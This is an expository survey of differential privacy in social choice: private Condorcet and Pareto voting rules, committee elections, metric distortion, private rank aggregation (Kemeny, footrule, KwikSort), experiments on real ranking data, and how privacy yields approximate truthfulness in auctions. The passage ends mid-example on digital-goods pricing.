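No voting rule with pure differential privacy can exactly satisfy the Condorcet criterion, the Condorcet loser criterion, Pareto efficiency or SD-efficiency. For each candidate, each of the first three standards requires that she have no chance of winning on some profile of votes. Under pure privacy, a candidate with no chance on one profile has no chance on any, so nobody could ever win. SD-efficiency fails too because it implies Pareto efficiency. If B can win although everyone prefers A, every voter would be happier if B's probability were moved to A.

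The approximate versions use ratios because differential privacy also limits ratios. A larger α, η or β is better, and the exact standard corresponds to an infinite value. At a value of 1, the favoured candidate only has to be at least as likely to win as the other.

### A Condorcet winner with a 40% chance

Suppose there is an odd number of voters and A, the Condorcet winner, leads B by a single vote. B beats everyone else. If one voter moves B above A, B becomes the Condorcet winner. Let p stand for the chances of winning before the change and q for the chances after it. Privacy limits how far each candidate's chance can move, and the approximate Condorcet criterion applies on both profiles, so

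p(A) ≤ e^ε × q(A) ≤ (e^ε/α) × q(B) ≤ (e^(2ε)/α) × p(B) ≤ (e^(2ε)/α²) × p(A).

Hence α can be at most e^ε. Li and colleagues show that a simple rule reaches this limit. If there is a Condorcet winner, the rule gives that candidate a weight of e^ε and every other candidate a weight of 1, then elects one with probability proportional to weight. If there is no Condorcet winner, it picks a candidate uniformly at random. With five candidates and ε = 1, the rule elects a Condorcet winner with probability e/(e + 4), or about 0.40, and each rival with probability about 0.15.

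No private rule can guarantee the Condorcet winner a higher chance. Suppose half of the other voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D, E and half rank them in the opposite order, so that every head-to-head contest is tied. Alice's first choice is then the Condorcet winner. Her five possible first choices give five profiles that differ only in her ballot, so any two are neighbours. If the Condorcet winner always has a chance of at least p, then on each profile the other four candidates must each have a chance of at least p × e^−ε. The chances add up to 1, so p is at most 1/(1 + 4e^−ε). At ε = 1, this limit is again 40% with five candidates, and it drops to 23% with ten. At ε = 0.1, it is 22% with five candidates, only slightly better than the 20% from drawing lots.

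This is consistent with the small decisive margins that a trusted counter needs, because α describes the worst profiles, where one ballot decides who the Condorcet winner is. A rule that takes the margin into account can do much better on other profiles. The table compares the simple rule with the general mechanism of Hillebrand and colleagues for five candidates at ε = 1. The general mechanism can also announce that there is no Condorcet winner.

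| Ballots that must change to alter the result | Winner's chance, simple rule | Winner's chance, general mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 40% | 47% |
| 5 | 40% | 71% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |
| 14 | 40% | 99.5% |

The simple rule is the best possible by the measure α, but it would be a bad way to run an election. Even when every voter ranks the same candidate first, the rule elects that candidate only 40% of the time, however many voters there are.

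### Unanimous preferences are easier to respect

For Pareto efficiency, the limit becomes less restrictive as the electorate grows. Suppose all n voters rank the candidates in the same order. Everybody prefers the first candidate to the second, the second to the third and so on, so each has at least β times the next one's chance. The first candidate's chance is therefore at least β^(m−1) times the last one's. Under a private rule that treats all candidates alike, no candidate's chance can be more than e^(nε) times another's. So β^(m−1) ≤ e^(nε), or

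β ≤ e^(nε/(m−1)).

With Borda scores, the exponential mechanism guarantees a ratio whose exponent is half that of this limit. A Borda score gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below her on each ballot, so one ballot can change it by up to m − 1 points. If all n voters rank A above B, A's score is at least n points higher than B's, and her chance of winning is at least e^(nε/(2(m−1))) times B's. With five candidates and ε = 1, that factor is 3.5 for ten voters and about 270,000 for a hundred, while the limits are 12 and 7 × 10^10.

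The two standards have different limits because they differ in how many ballots must change to reverse what they require. Changing a single ballot can replace one Condorcet winner with another, but all n voters must change their ballots to turn "everyone prefers A to B" into "everyone prefers B to A".

The results for SD-efficiency look better than they are. Li and colleagues give a rule a level between 0 and 1, where 1 is the exact standard. Their best private rule draws one ballot at random, then elects each candidate on it with e^ε times the probability of the one ranked last. With five candidates and ε = 1, its level is 0.92, but a rule that ignores the ballots and draws a candidate at random already has a level of 0.8. If all voters submit the same ranking, the private rule elects their favourite only 23% of the time, so electing her for certain would multiply her chance by more than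 four. The rule's level is still high because it depends only on the smallest proportional improvement in the chance of electing one of the voters' top one, two, three or four candidates. That smallest improvement is for the top four, whose combined chance rises by just 9%, from 92% to 100%.

A stricter standard, PC-efficiency (for pairwise comparison), compares two lotteries by how often each would produce the winner a voter prefers. Private rules cannot satisfy even an approximate version. If all voters agree, electing their favourite for certain never gives a worse winner than the private rule's draw and sometimes gives a better one. The ratio of better to worse is therefore infinite, which exceeds any finite approximation factor.

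### Criteria that compete for the same ratio

Without privacy, a single rule can satisfy both Condorcet criteria exactly, because no candidate can be both the Condorcet winner and the Condorcet loser. When the rule must be private and there are at least three candidates, satisfying one criterion more closely means satisfying the other less closely.

Suppose k + 1 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D, E and k voters rank them in reverse. A is the Condorcet winner and E the Condorcet loser, and if one of the k + 1 voters reverses her ballot, A and E trade places. A's chance must be at least α times C's, and C's must be at least η times E's, so A's must be at least α × η times E's. The argument that limited α now limits the product:

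α × η ≤ e^ε.

Privacy limits the ratio a rule can guarantee between the top and bottom candidates' chances of winning, and this ratio must be divided between the two criteria. Li and colleagues show that a rule can divide it in any proportion by choosing at random between the simple Condorcet rule and a similar one that penalises only the Condorcet loser. The table shows the chances for five candidates at ε = 1 when both a Condorcet winner and a Condorcet loser exist.

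| Rule | Condorcet winner | Each of the other three | Condorcet loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the winner | 40.5% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Choose between the rules by a coin flip | 31.7% | 18.9% | 11.7% |
| Penalise the loser | 22.9% | 22.9% | 8.4% |

Without privacy, a voting rule can also satisfy both Pareto efficiency and the Condorcet criterion, but a private rule designed for one can do badly on the other. Suppose 51 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D, E and 49 rank them B, C, D, E, A. A beats every other candidate head-to-head by 51 to 49, but B has 349 Borda points to A's 204. At ε = 1, the Borda mechanism makes B about 74 million times more likely to win than A. The simple Condorcet rule can do badly on Pareto efficiency. If all the voters submit the same ranking, it gives their second choice and their last choice the same chance of winning.

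That shows a conflict between two particular rules, but the proven conflict between the standards themselves is much weaker. For a rule that treats all candidates alike, Li and colleagues prove that α × β^(m−2) ≤ e^(nε). This adds to the separate limits on α and β only when there are fewer voters than losing candidates, as when three people choose among ten proposals. In that example, at ε = 1, the upper limit on β falls from 1.40 to 1.28 if α is at its maximum. For larger electorates, the theorem leaves open whether one rule could reach the best possible values of both α and β.

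The other proven conflicts are also small in elections of ordinary size. With ten voters, five candidates and ε = 1, a private rule's SD-efficiency level must differ from 1 by at least about 11 parts in a million. Requiring the best possible α raises this minimum gap to 18 parts in a million.

### Adding noise to each contest

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Condorcet Voting*, had earlier tried adding noise to each head-to-head contest. Their rule elects the Condorcet winner of the noisy results if there is one, and otherwise draws new noise and tries again. The expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of candidates, m. But a candidate's chance of election is proportional to the product of her chances of winning each of her noisy contests, so a computer can calculate all the chances directly in about m² steps.

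In one version, each contest keeps its true result with probability e^λ/(1 + e^λ), where λ controls the noise. One ballot can reverse many contests at once, so λ has to be much smaller than ε. The paper proves that with m candidates, the rule guarantees ε = 2(m − 1)λ, so five candidates and λ = 1/8 give ε = 1. The Condorcet winner's chance is then at least 1.13 times each rival's, compared with a theoretical maximum of 2.72. A unanimous electorate gets its favourite only 25% of the time.

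Another version uses the size of each lead. A candidate who leads a contest by w votes wins the noisy contest with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λw/2)). At the same λ, a Condorcet winner who leads every rival by at least 74 votes is elected at least 99% of the time, however large the electorate. Reversing a 74-vote lead takes at least 37 changed ballots, so this version needs a larger margin than the general mechanism, which needs 14 ballots.

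When the leads are small, this version may elect another candidate more often than the Condorcet winner. Suppose 51 voters rank A, B, C, D, E and 50 rank B, C, D, E, A. A beats every other candidate by one vote, while B beats C, D and E unanimously. To be elected, A has to win four noisy contests that are close to coin flips, while B has to win only one. At λ = 0.5, which guarantees only ε = 4, A is elected 19% of the time and B 81%. This violates even the weakest approximate Condorcet criterion, α = 1, though it is not obviously a bad result, since every voter ranks B first or second and nearly half rank A last.

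Li and colleagues also analyse a version that adds Laplace noise to each lead, and give it the same privacy bound. That bound looks too low, because one ballot can change a lead by two votes. If a candidate is far behind in a contest, this can change her chance of winning it by a factor of e^(2λ), while the proof allows only e^λ.

### Committees

When voters elect a committee, a majority might take every seat, so some standards also protect minorities. *Differentially Private Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies elections in which n voters approve any number of candidates and k candidates win seats. One such standard, justified representation, requires that if at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters must approve somebody on the committee. With 100 voters and five seats, this protects any group of at least 20 who approve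 the same candidate.

The approximate version requires every committee that meets the standard to be more likely, by a given factor, than every committee that fails it. Privacy limits this factor to at most e^ε. Suppose 20 voters approve only A, 19 approve only B and the other 61 approve everyone else. A and four of the others make a fair committee, but B and the same four do not, because they leave out A's supporters. If one of A's supporters switches to B, only the second committee is fair. The rest of the argument is the same as for the Condorcet criterion.

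Li and colleagues' best rule reaches e^(ε/2) by assigning a weight of e^(ε/2) to every committee that meets the standard and 1 to every other. The exponent is ε/2 rather than ε because one ballot can change whether many committees meet the standard, and so change the sum of the weights.

Such a ratio guarantees very little when few committees qualify. Suppose there are ten candidates, three seats and 99 voters, of whom 33 approve only A, 33 only B and 33 only C. The committee of A, B and C is the only one of the 120 possible committees that represents all three groups. At ε = 1, the rule elects it 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% if the committee were chosen uniformly at random.

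A cruder mechanism in the same paper does far better here, electing A, B and C 95% of the time. It fills the seats one at a time, giving each remaining candidate a weight of e^(approvals × ε/(2k)). However, it has no specific protection for minorities. If 60 of the 99 voters approve A, B and C and the other 39 approve only D, D's supporters are entitled to representation, but the mechanism leaves D out about 95% of the time.

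Pareto efficiency is also harder to achieve for committees. One committee dominates another if every voter approves at least as many of its members and at least one voter approves more. A single voter's approval can therefore determine whether one committee dominates another, so a large electorate no longer helps. Li and colleagues show that with at least n + 2k − 1 candidates, a dominating committee's guaranteed advantage can be at most e^(ε/k). At ε = 1 with three seats, that limit is a factor of 1.40, while the seat-by-seat mechanism guarantees 1.18.

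Privacy can even create a conflict between a standard and a stronger form of it. Proportional justified representation gives larger groups a claim to more seats, so every committee that satisfies it also satisfies the basic standard. Yet under privacy, the product of the two approximate levels can be at most e^ε. The stronger standard separates proportional committees from those that are only basically fair, and the basic standard separates these from unfair ones, so the two levels again share a single ratio.

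The rule for justified representation is also hard to compute because it requires checking every possible committee, and there are about 10 billion when 50 candidates compete for ten seats. The seat-by-seat mechanism needs only the approval totals.

### How far the winner is from the voters

Axioms don't distinguish narrow failures from disastrous ones, whereas metric distortion measures how bad the outcome is. It models voters and candidates as points in a space, such as a map or a range of political opinions, with voters ranking the candidates from nearest to farthest. The voting rule uses the rankings but has no access to the distances. Its distortion is the largest possible ratio between the voters' average distance to the winner and their average distance to the best candidate. For a randomised rule, we use the expected distance to the winner.

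Suppose A and B live two kilometres apart. Half the voters live next to B, and the other half live midway between the candidates and slightly prefer A. The vote is tied, but the average distance is 1.5 km to A and 0.5 km to B. A deterministic rule that elects A therefore gives an average distance three times the minimum. If the rule elects B instead, the mirror image of this arrangement produces the same factor. A coin flip gives an expected distance of 1 km, which is a factor of 2. Sakaue and colleagues report earlier findings that 3 is the best possible distortion for deterministic rules, while a randomised rule can achieve 2.753.

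Random dictatorship, which elects a randomly chosen voter's favourite, has a distortion of at most 3 − 2/n for n voters. It is differentially private with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, but it can still fully expose a voter's favourite. If ten voters each favour a different candidate, the result always reveals the chosen voter's favourite to an observer who knows the other nine ballots.

One repair is to add s made-up ballots for each candidate before the draw. One voter's switch can then change a candidate's chance of winning by a factor of at most (s + 1)/s, which gives pure differential privacy at ε = ln(1 + 1/s). Adding ten per candidate brings ε below 0.1. In an election with 1,000 voters and five candidates, the rule would then draw a made-up ballot about 5% of the time.

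But this makes the distortion infinite, as does any other rule with pure differential privacy. Suppose all the voters live exactly where A lives, and B lives elsewhere. The best average distance is zero, so any chance of electing B makes the ratio infinite. A rule with finite distortion must therefore elect a unanimous favourite with certainty, which pure differential privacy rules out.

This is partly an artifact of how distortion is measured. With 100 voters at ε = 1, the chance of electing B that privacy forces could be as small as 4 × 10^−44, which would matter only if B were extremely far away. The allowance δ that finite distortion requires is often just as negligible. If the ballots change one at a time from unanimous support for A to unanimous support for B, B's chance must rise from 0 to 1, and each change can multiply it by at most e^ε and then add at most δ. Sakaue and colleagues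 conclude that δ must be at least 1/(1 + e^ε + … + e^((n−1)ε)), which gives the following values for 100 voters.

| ε | Smallest δ that finite distortion allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.0058 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 × 10^−6 |
| 1 | 6.4 × 10^−44 |

So the bound is demanding only when ε is about 1/n or less, the very strong privacy that random dictatorship aims for.

### A private rule with distortion below 3

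As the electorate grows, random dictatorship's distortion approaches 3. Sakaue and colleagues asked whether a private rule could stay below 3 by a fixed amount, however many voters and candidates there are. They started from Cai and colleagues' 2026 theorem that every profile has a list of K candidates, where K is the same for every election and candidates can repeat. Drawing the winner uniformly at random from that list gives a distortion below 3 by a fixed amount.

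Choosing one such list for each profile would not be private, because a single ballot might change the choice. The new rule instead draws a list at random from all possible lists, strongly favouring those with low distortion, as the exponential mechanism does. It then draws the winner from that list.

The usual privacy proof does not work here because one ballot can change a bad list's distortion enormously, even from a finite value to infinity. Sakaue and colleagues show that this cannot happen to a good list. If a list's distortion is low, changing one of n ballots changes it by at most a constant divided by n. The rule rarely draws a bad list, and δ covers the cases where it does. For any δ between 0 and 1 and a large enough electorate, the rule is private with

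ε ≤ C × (ln m + ln(1/δ) + 1)/n,

where C is a constant. The guarantee therefore improves as more people vote, while the distortion stays below 3. If δ is 1/n, then ε is of order (log m + log n)/n. The lower bound shows that when ε is of order 1/n, δ must be at least of that order too, so the result is close to the best possible, apart from logarithms. Nobody knows whether the dependence on the number of candidates is necessary.

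The rule also keeps the outcome more stable than random dictatorship does. If 99 voters are at candidate A's position and one is at B's, removing that one voter shifts 1% of random dictatorship's probability from B to A. This moves the lottery by 1% of the distance between the candidates, which is as large as the best possible average distance from voters to the winner. The ratio is the same with a million voters if all but one are at A's position. Under the new rule, the largest such ratio shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of voters.

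For now, the result is purely theoretical. The proof's conservative constants guarantee a distortion only 5.9 × 10^−9 below 3 and require lists with at least a billion entries. Even with two candidates, there would be 2 to the power of a billion lists to compare, and there is no known efficient way to draw from them. With the same constants, the privacy guarantee holds only from around 10^19 voters.

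At realistic sizes, an older and much simpler rule by Kempe has a better distortion guarantee. It usually applies random dictatorship, but with probability 1/(m − 1) it chooses a candidate with probability proportional to the square of her number of first-place votes. Its distortion is at most 3 − 2/m, or 2.6 with five candidates, and Sakaue and colleagues show that it is private with ε = 0 and δ of at most 9/n. That δ is its weakness, because random dictatorship can expose a voter with a δ of the same order. Under the new rule, δ can be as small as we like, and each tenfold reduction adds only about 2.3C/n to the bound on ε.

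## Combining full rankings privately

Many group decisions need an order, not just a winner. A search service may merge several lists of results, and a recommender system may combine its users' preferences into one list. Publishing the ballots risks identifying voters, even if names are removed. Hay, Elagina and Miklau's *Differentially Private Rank Aggregation* describes how the administrators of the Hugo Awards for science fiction planned in 2015 to release anonymised nominations so that people could test a new counting system, then realised that they could still identify individuals. Instead, a trusted body can keep the ballots private and publish one combined ranking with differential privacy.

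### Two measures of disagreement

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of items that they put in opposite orders. A Kemeny ranking minimises the average Kendall tau distance to the voters' rankings. The footrule distance adds up how many places each item moves from one ranking to the other, and a footrule ranking minimises the average footrule distance to the voters' rankings. Suppose three voters rank four items, and we compare their ballots with the ranking A, B, C, D.

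| Voter | Ranking | Kendall tau distance | Footrule distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B, A, C, D | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | D, A, B, C | 3 | 6 |
| Total | | 4 | 8 |

A, B, C, D is the only Kemeny ranking here, since every other order has a total Kendall tau distance of at least 5. Under the footrule, it ties with B, A, C, D at a total of 8. The footrule distance is always between one and two times the Kendall tau distance.

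### Why a ranking costs more than a winner

Ten items form 45 pairs, and one ballot can affect the count for every pair. If the other voters are tied on every pair, as in the earlier Condorcet winner example, Alice's ballot breaks all 45 ties and the Kemeny ranking is the one she submitted. Her 3,628,800 possible ballots therefore produce 3,628,800 neighbouring profiles, each with a different correct ranking. At ε = 1, no private rule can guarantee the correct ranking with a probability above about one in 1.3 million. The corresponding limit for electing a Condorcet winner among ten candidates was 23%.

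Hay and colleagues prove a general version of this result for neighbours that differ by one added or removed ballot. A rule that returns the Kemeny ranking of ten items at least 99% of the time on every large profile needs an ε of at least 9.85.

Researchers therefore look for a ranking that is nearly as good as the best one. An (α, β)-approximation has an expected average distance of at most α times the smallest possible average, plus β. For Kemeny rankings, β is measured in disagreements per voter. A random ranking of ten items disagrees with each voter on an average of 22.5 of the 45 pairs, so β is useful only if it is well below 22.5.

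### Scoring every ranking

The exponential mechanism can treat every possible ranking as an outcome and score each one by minus its total number of pairwise disagreements with the ballots. With ten items, one ballot changes a score by at most 45. At ε = 1, the general accuracy bound implies that, with 99% probability, the chosen ranking has at most 90 × ln(3,628,800/0.01), or about 1,774, more disagreements than the best ranking. With 1,000 voters, that is about 1.8 per voter. At ε = 0.1, the bound rises to 17.7 per voter, which makes it nearly useless.

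For m items and n voters, α is 1 and β is of order m³ log m/(εn). The effect of one ballot contributes a factor of m² to β, and the logarithm of the number of rankings contributes a factor of m log m.

A computer can easily score all the rankings of ten items, but 20 items have 2.4 × 10^18 possible rankings. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even without privacy and with only four voters. Hay and colleagues draw a ranking from the right distribution without listing every ranking. Their method inserts the items one at a time and starts again if later items make the early choices too improbable. It can take exponential time, but in most of their tests it finished within a few seconds. They avoided the usual approximate sampling methods because sampling from a slightly wrong distribution might not preserve privacy.

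### Adding noise to the pairwise counts

A ranking's total Kendall tau distance from the ballots depends only on how many voters prefer each item to each other item. In *Private Rank Aggregation in Central and Local Models*, Alabi, Ghazi and colleagues (2021) add noise to these counts and then run an ordinary ranking algorithm on them. With ten items at ε = 1, each of the 45 counts gets Laplace noise of scale 45, so it is off by 45 votes on average. The errors total about 2,025 votes, or two disagreements per voter among 1,000 people. The best ranking for the noisy counts can be worse than the true best by at most twice this total error.

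A known polynomial-time algorithm finds a ranking within a factor of 1 + ξ of the best one, where ξ (xi) is any positive constant. Running it on the noisy counts gives α = 1 + ξ and a β of order m⁴/(εn).

If the guarantee allows a small δ, Gaussian noise can replace Laplace noise. Its scale grows with the square root of the number of counts that a ballot changes, which reduces β to order m³/(εn) times √ln(1/δ). The √ln(1/δ) factor matters for short lists. With ten items, ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, a standard formula for Gaussian noise gives an average error of about 29 votes per count, compared with 45 for Laplace noise, a much smaller improvement than the tenfold one that the powers of m suggest.

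KwikSort, a ranking algorithm modelled on quicksort, needs only some of the pairwise counts. It picks a random item as a pivot, puts each other item before or after the pivot according to the majority preference, and then sorts the two groups the same way. On average it makes about 24 of the 45 possible comparisons for ten items, and 648 of 4,950 for a hundred. For m items, it needs about m log m comparisons, so each one can have a larger share of the privacy budget.

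Alabi and colleagues set a limit on the number of comparisons in advance. In the rare cases when KwikSort exceeds it, they switch to the method that adds noise to every count. Hay and colleagues had tried a similar algorithm that put the unsorted items in random order, which leaves a small expected error no matter how many people vote.

KwikSort lowers β to order m³ log m/(εn) under pure privacy, and to order m^2.5 × √(log m × log(1/δ))/(εn) under (ε, δ)-privacy, but it raises α to 5 + ξ. Without noise, KwikSort is within a factor of 2 of the optimum. That guarantee requires that anyone who ranks A before C also ranks A before B or B before C. Real rankings always meet this condition, but noisy counts can violate it.

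### How small the error can be

Alabi and colleagues also prove lower bounds by turning a set of yes-or-no answers into rankings. They create two items for each question and add a block of filler items that everyone ranks in the same order. Someone who answers yes ranks the question's first item above the fillers and its second item below them, and someone who answers no does the opposite. If the published ranking reverses a person's order for a question, it disagrees with that person at least once for every filler. A ranking with few disagreements must therefore reveal the majority's answer to most of the questions.

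With m/3 questions and m/3 fillers, one can choose a set of answer sheets whose size grows exponentially with m, any two of which differ on about half the questions. Suppose everyone submits the same sheet from this set. An accurate mechanism must usually return a ranking close to that sheet, and no ranking is close to two sheets in the set. By group privacy, the packing argument then shows that n must be at least of order m/ε. For a single winner, the same argument had only m clear outcomes, so the bound it gave was logarithmic in m.

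With fewer voters, a purely private mechanism has an error of order m², the same as if it ignored the ballots. Any formula for β that holds for every electorate must therefore be at least of order m³/(εn). When δ is much smaller than 1/n, the minimum number of voters is of order √m/ε, and the bound becomes m^2.5/(εn). This result relies on earlier proofs that publishing the majority answers to too many questions violates privacy, even without the exact counts.

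Both bounds hold for any constant α, but their proofs cover only these small electorates. When α is above 1, the proofs don't rule out an error that shrinks faster than 1/n once there are many more voters.

### A shortcut through the footrule

KwikSort nearly reaches the lower bounds for β, but its α of 5 is large. *Improved Differentially Private Algorithms for Rank Aggregation* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2025) reduces α to 2 by computing a private footrule ranking instead.

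A footrule ranking can be computed quickly because finding it is a matching problem between items and positions. Each placement of an item has a penalty, which is the average distance between that position and the item's positions on the voters' ballots, and the footrule ranking has the smallest total penalty. With m items there are m² penalties, and only these need noise to make the ranking private.

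Hillebrand and colleagues group the positions into a binary tree, because one ballot affects an item's cost in every position and adding noise to each cost separately would require more noise than necessary. With eight positions, the blocks are 1–4 and 5–8, then 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, then the single positions. For each item and block, the mechanism adds noise to two totals: the number of voters who put the item in the block, and the sum of how far past the block's start those voters put it.

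These totals are enough to calculate every cost. For example, the positions other than 3 split into the blocks 1–2, 4 and 5–8. Suppose 40 voters put an item in block 5–8, and its distances from position 5 add up to 60. Position 5 is two places from position 3, so these voters contribute 60 + 40 × 2 = 140 to the item's total distance from position 3. Adding similar sums for the other two blocks gives the total, and dividing by n gives the average.

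A ballot puts an item in only one block at each level, and the small blocks involve only small distances. With 1,024 items, changing one ballot can alter one item's total distances by a combined 524,288 places across all positions. The block totals, with each count multiplied by its block size, change by at most about 4,100. Each total distance then combines noise from up to ten blocks, which offsets only part of this reduction.

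The resulting footrule ranking has α = 1. Its β is of order m³ log m/(εn) under pure privacy and, ignoring logarithmic factors, m^2.5/(εn) under approximate privacy (δ > 0). The lower bounds also apply to the footrule, so these errors are close to the best possible. Because the footrule distance is between one and two times the Kendall tau distance, the same ranking is a 2-approximation for Kemeny with the same β.

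The table compares the methods for Kemeny rankings. Each entry gives a power of m, to be divided by εn, and then the result for ten items, 1,000 voters and ε = 1. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the dependence on δ, so the numbers show only how the formulas compare.

| Method | α | β, pure privacy | β, with a small δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential mechanism | 1 | m³: 1 | same |
| Noise on every count | 1 + ξ | m⁴: 10 | m³: 1 |
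| KwikSort | 5 + ξ | m³: 1 | m^2.5: 0.3 |
| Footrule ranking | 2 | m³: 1 | m^2.5: 0.3 |
| Newer near-exact method | 1 + ξ | m^(27/7): 7.2 | m^(65/22): 0.9 |
| Lower bound | any constant | m³: 1 | m^2.5: 0.3 |

The factor α can matter more than β. Suppose the best ranking of ten items disagrees with the average voter on 10 of the 45 pairs. A factor of 5 allows 50 disagreements, more than the 45 pairs that exist, so it rules out no ranking. A factor of 2 allows 20, only slightly better than the 22.5 expected from a random ranking. Both guarantees are weak unless the voters largely agree.

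In the local model, the footrule method also gives a factor of 2. Its β is of order m^2.5/(ε√n), or about 10 in the example. It needs one round of messages, whereas the local version of KwikSort needs about log m rounds. Hillebrand and colleagues know of no lower bounds specific to the local model.

### Getting closer to the best ranking

Hillebrand and colleagues also developed the near-exact method in the table. They start by observing that the earlier analysis of noisy counts overestimates the error, because it adds up the sizes of the individual errors as if they all had the same sign. Independent errors partly cancel in the total cost of a ranking. With Gaussian noise, this would reduce β from order m³ to about m^2.5.

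A noisy count can be negative, and the fast ranking algorithm doesn't accept negative numbers. Replacing them with zero pushes all those errors in the same direction, so they no longer cancel. Hillebrand and colleagues' mechanism treats lopsided pairs differently. If 90% of voters prefer A to B, it replaces the shares of 90% and 10% with 80% and 0%, and adds noise only to the 80%, which is then very unlikely to become negative.

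This works when n is at least of order m log m. For smaller electorates, they group the positions into buckets and use existing private methods to count how many people have two given attributes, such as "A in the top bucket" and "B in the second". The unusual exponents in the table come from the case of small electorates.

The improvement is mainly of theoretical interest. Even with 1,000 items, the new exponents reduce β by a factor of only 2.7 under pure privacy and 1.4 when a nonzero δ is allowed, ignoring logarithmic factors. Nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can achieve both an approximation factor near 1 and the smallest possible β for any number of voters.

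### Experiments with sushi and jokes

Private rankings of real data have been much more accurate than the worst-case guarantees suggest. Hay and colleagues compared the exponential mechanism, a private KwikSort and a simpler method that adds noise to each item's Borda total and sorts the results. They used rankings of ten kinds of sushi by people across Japan, and rankings of 40 jokes by about 4,000 people. (Their description of the sushi data gives 1,000 voters, but their results give 5,000.)

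On the sushi data, all three private methods almost matched their non-private versions at ε = 1 and ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.01 they were noticeably less accurate on both data sets. Here too, ε applies to adding or removing one ballot.

Surprisingly, the Borda method did best. Hay and colleagues suspect this is because the voters agreed enough to keep the Borda totals far apart. With 5,000 sushi voters and ε = 0.1, the noise in the difference between two totals has a standard deviation of 900 points. If two items' average positions differ by half a place, their totals differ by 2,500 points, and the noise reverses their order less than 1% of the time. The Borda method also did best on artificial rankings of up to 45 items when there were few voters relative to the number of items.

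An older method did far worse. *The Application of Differential Privacy for Rank Aggregation* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) proposed adding noise to the number of voters who submitted each possible ranking. Analysts could then apply any voting rule to the noisy counts. Each count needs little noise because one ballot changes only one of them, but ten items have 3.6 million possible rankings, nearly all with a count of zero. In Hay and colleagues' version, the noise at ε = 0.1 adds up to a standard deviation of about 115,000 points in the difference between two Borda totals, while the largest possible true difference with 5,000 voters is 45,000. In their tests, the result was about as good as a random ranking.

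Experiments in the local model needed a larger ε. Yan, Li and Liu (2020), in *Private Rank Aggregation under Local Differential Privacy*, asked each voter to compare a few random pairs and used randomized response to hide the answers. They tested this on the sushi data, two sets of about 800 rankings of four items from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and artificial data. A trusted body running KwikSort came close to the non-private result at ε = 0.1, but for 5,000 voters in the local model, Yan and colleagues recommend ε = 1 with up to 15 items and ε = 3 with more.

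They also found that asking each voter roughly ε/2 questions works best, which means only one when ε is 2 or less. Asking more would divide the privacy budget further and make every answer noisier. With ten items, 5,000 voters and one question each, every pair gets about 111 answers. At ε = 1, if voters prefer one item by 60% to 40%, the noisy answers as a whole favour the less popular item about 16% of the time.

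### When people compare only some pairs

Some surveys ask each person to compare some pairs of items instead of collecting full rankings. Xu, Sun and Cheng (2024) study this case in *Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings*. They assume that every item has a hidden quality, and that the difference in quality between two items determines the probability that someone prefers one to the other. In the widely used Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a difference of 1 gives a 73% probability of preferring the higher-quality item, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

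Randomized response distorts these probabilities. At ε = 1 they become 61% and 68%, which in the model correspond to quality differences of 0.43 and 0.74. The second is no longer twice the first, so the noisy answers don't fit any consistent set of qualities. Xu and colleagues correct each answer so that it is right on average, then give more weight to people who chose a larger ε. In simulations and on a real data set, this recovered both full rankings and lists of the top items better than counting the noisy answers.

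By their error bound, the noise multiplies the number of people needed for the same accuracy by about 4.7 if everyone chooses ε = 1, and by about 400 if everyone chooses ε = 0.1. No other method can do much better under this model. But ε here covers only a single comparison, so someone who compares all 45 pairs of ten items at ε = 1 could have a total privacy loss of up to 45.

Cai, Chakraborty and Wang (2025), in *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, develop one method that hides a single comparison and another that hides everything one person contributed. They prove that each method has the best possible rate of error for its privacy guarantee.

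## Auctions and honest reporting: what privacy does for incentives

The accuracy guarantees so far compare the outcome with what people reported. If people lie to get a better result, a mechanism can follow their reports and still choose badly. For example, voters may abandon a hopeless favourite for the less bad of two front-runners, and buyers may understate what they would pay. A mechanism is truthful if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. McSherry and Talwar noticed that differential privacy makes a mechanism approximately truthful, because someone who can barely affect the outcome has little to gain by lying.

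### Why lying gains so little

Suppose Alice gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and wants the highest expected utility. For now, she cares only about the outcome and not about privacy itself. Let p(o) be the probability of outcome o if she is honest and q(o) its probability if she lies. The two profiles are neighbours, so q(o) ≤ e^ε × p(o) for every outcome. Multiplying both sides by her utility u(o) and adding up gives

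Σ q(o) × u(o) ≤ e^ε × Σ p(o) × u(o).

The left side is her expected utility if she lies, and the sum on the right is her expected utility if she is honest. Honest utility is at most 1, so lying gains her at most e^ε − 1. That is 0.105 at ε = 0.1, but 1.72 at ε = 1, which is no limit because no gain can exceed 1. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, applies the inequality in the other direction and gets a limit of 1 − e^−ε. This is always below ε, but still allows a gain of 0.63 at ε = 1. Good incentives therefore require a smaller ε than many people would accept for privacy alone.

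Differential privacy limits how much Alice can gain by lying, whatever her utility function, so the designer doesn't need to know what she wants. But the limit is a fraction of the difference between her best and worst outcomes. At ε = 0.01, a company with $10 million at stake could still gain up to about $100,000 by lying.

If k people coordinate their lies, group privacy still limits what each can gain, with kε in place of ε. At ε = 0.01, each member of a group of ten can gain at most 0.105. Exactly truthful mechanisms often have no protection against groups. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder acting alone can gain by lying. But if the top two bidders collude, the runner-up can bid nothing and save the winner money. Repetition is also less of a problem for private mechanisms, since two auctions at ε = 0.01 have the same guarantee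 as one at ε = 0.02.

### One price for every buyer

McSherry and Talwar applied the idea to digital goods, such as songs or software, which a seller can copy at no cost. Each buyer reports the most she would pay, and the seller sets one price for everybody. Suppose the bids are $1, $1, $1 and $3.01.

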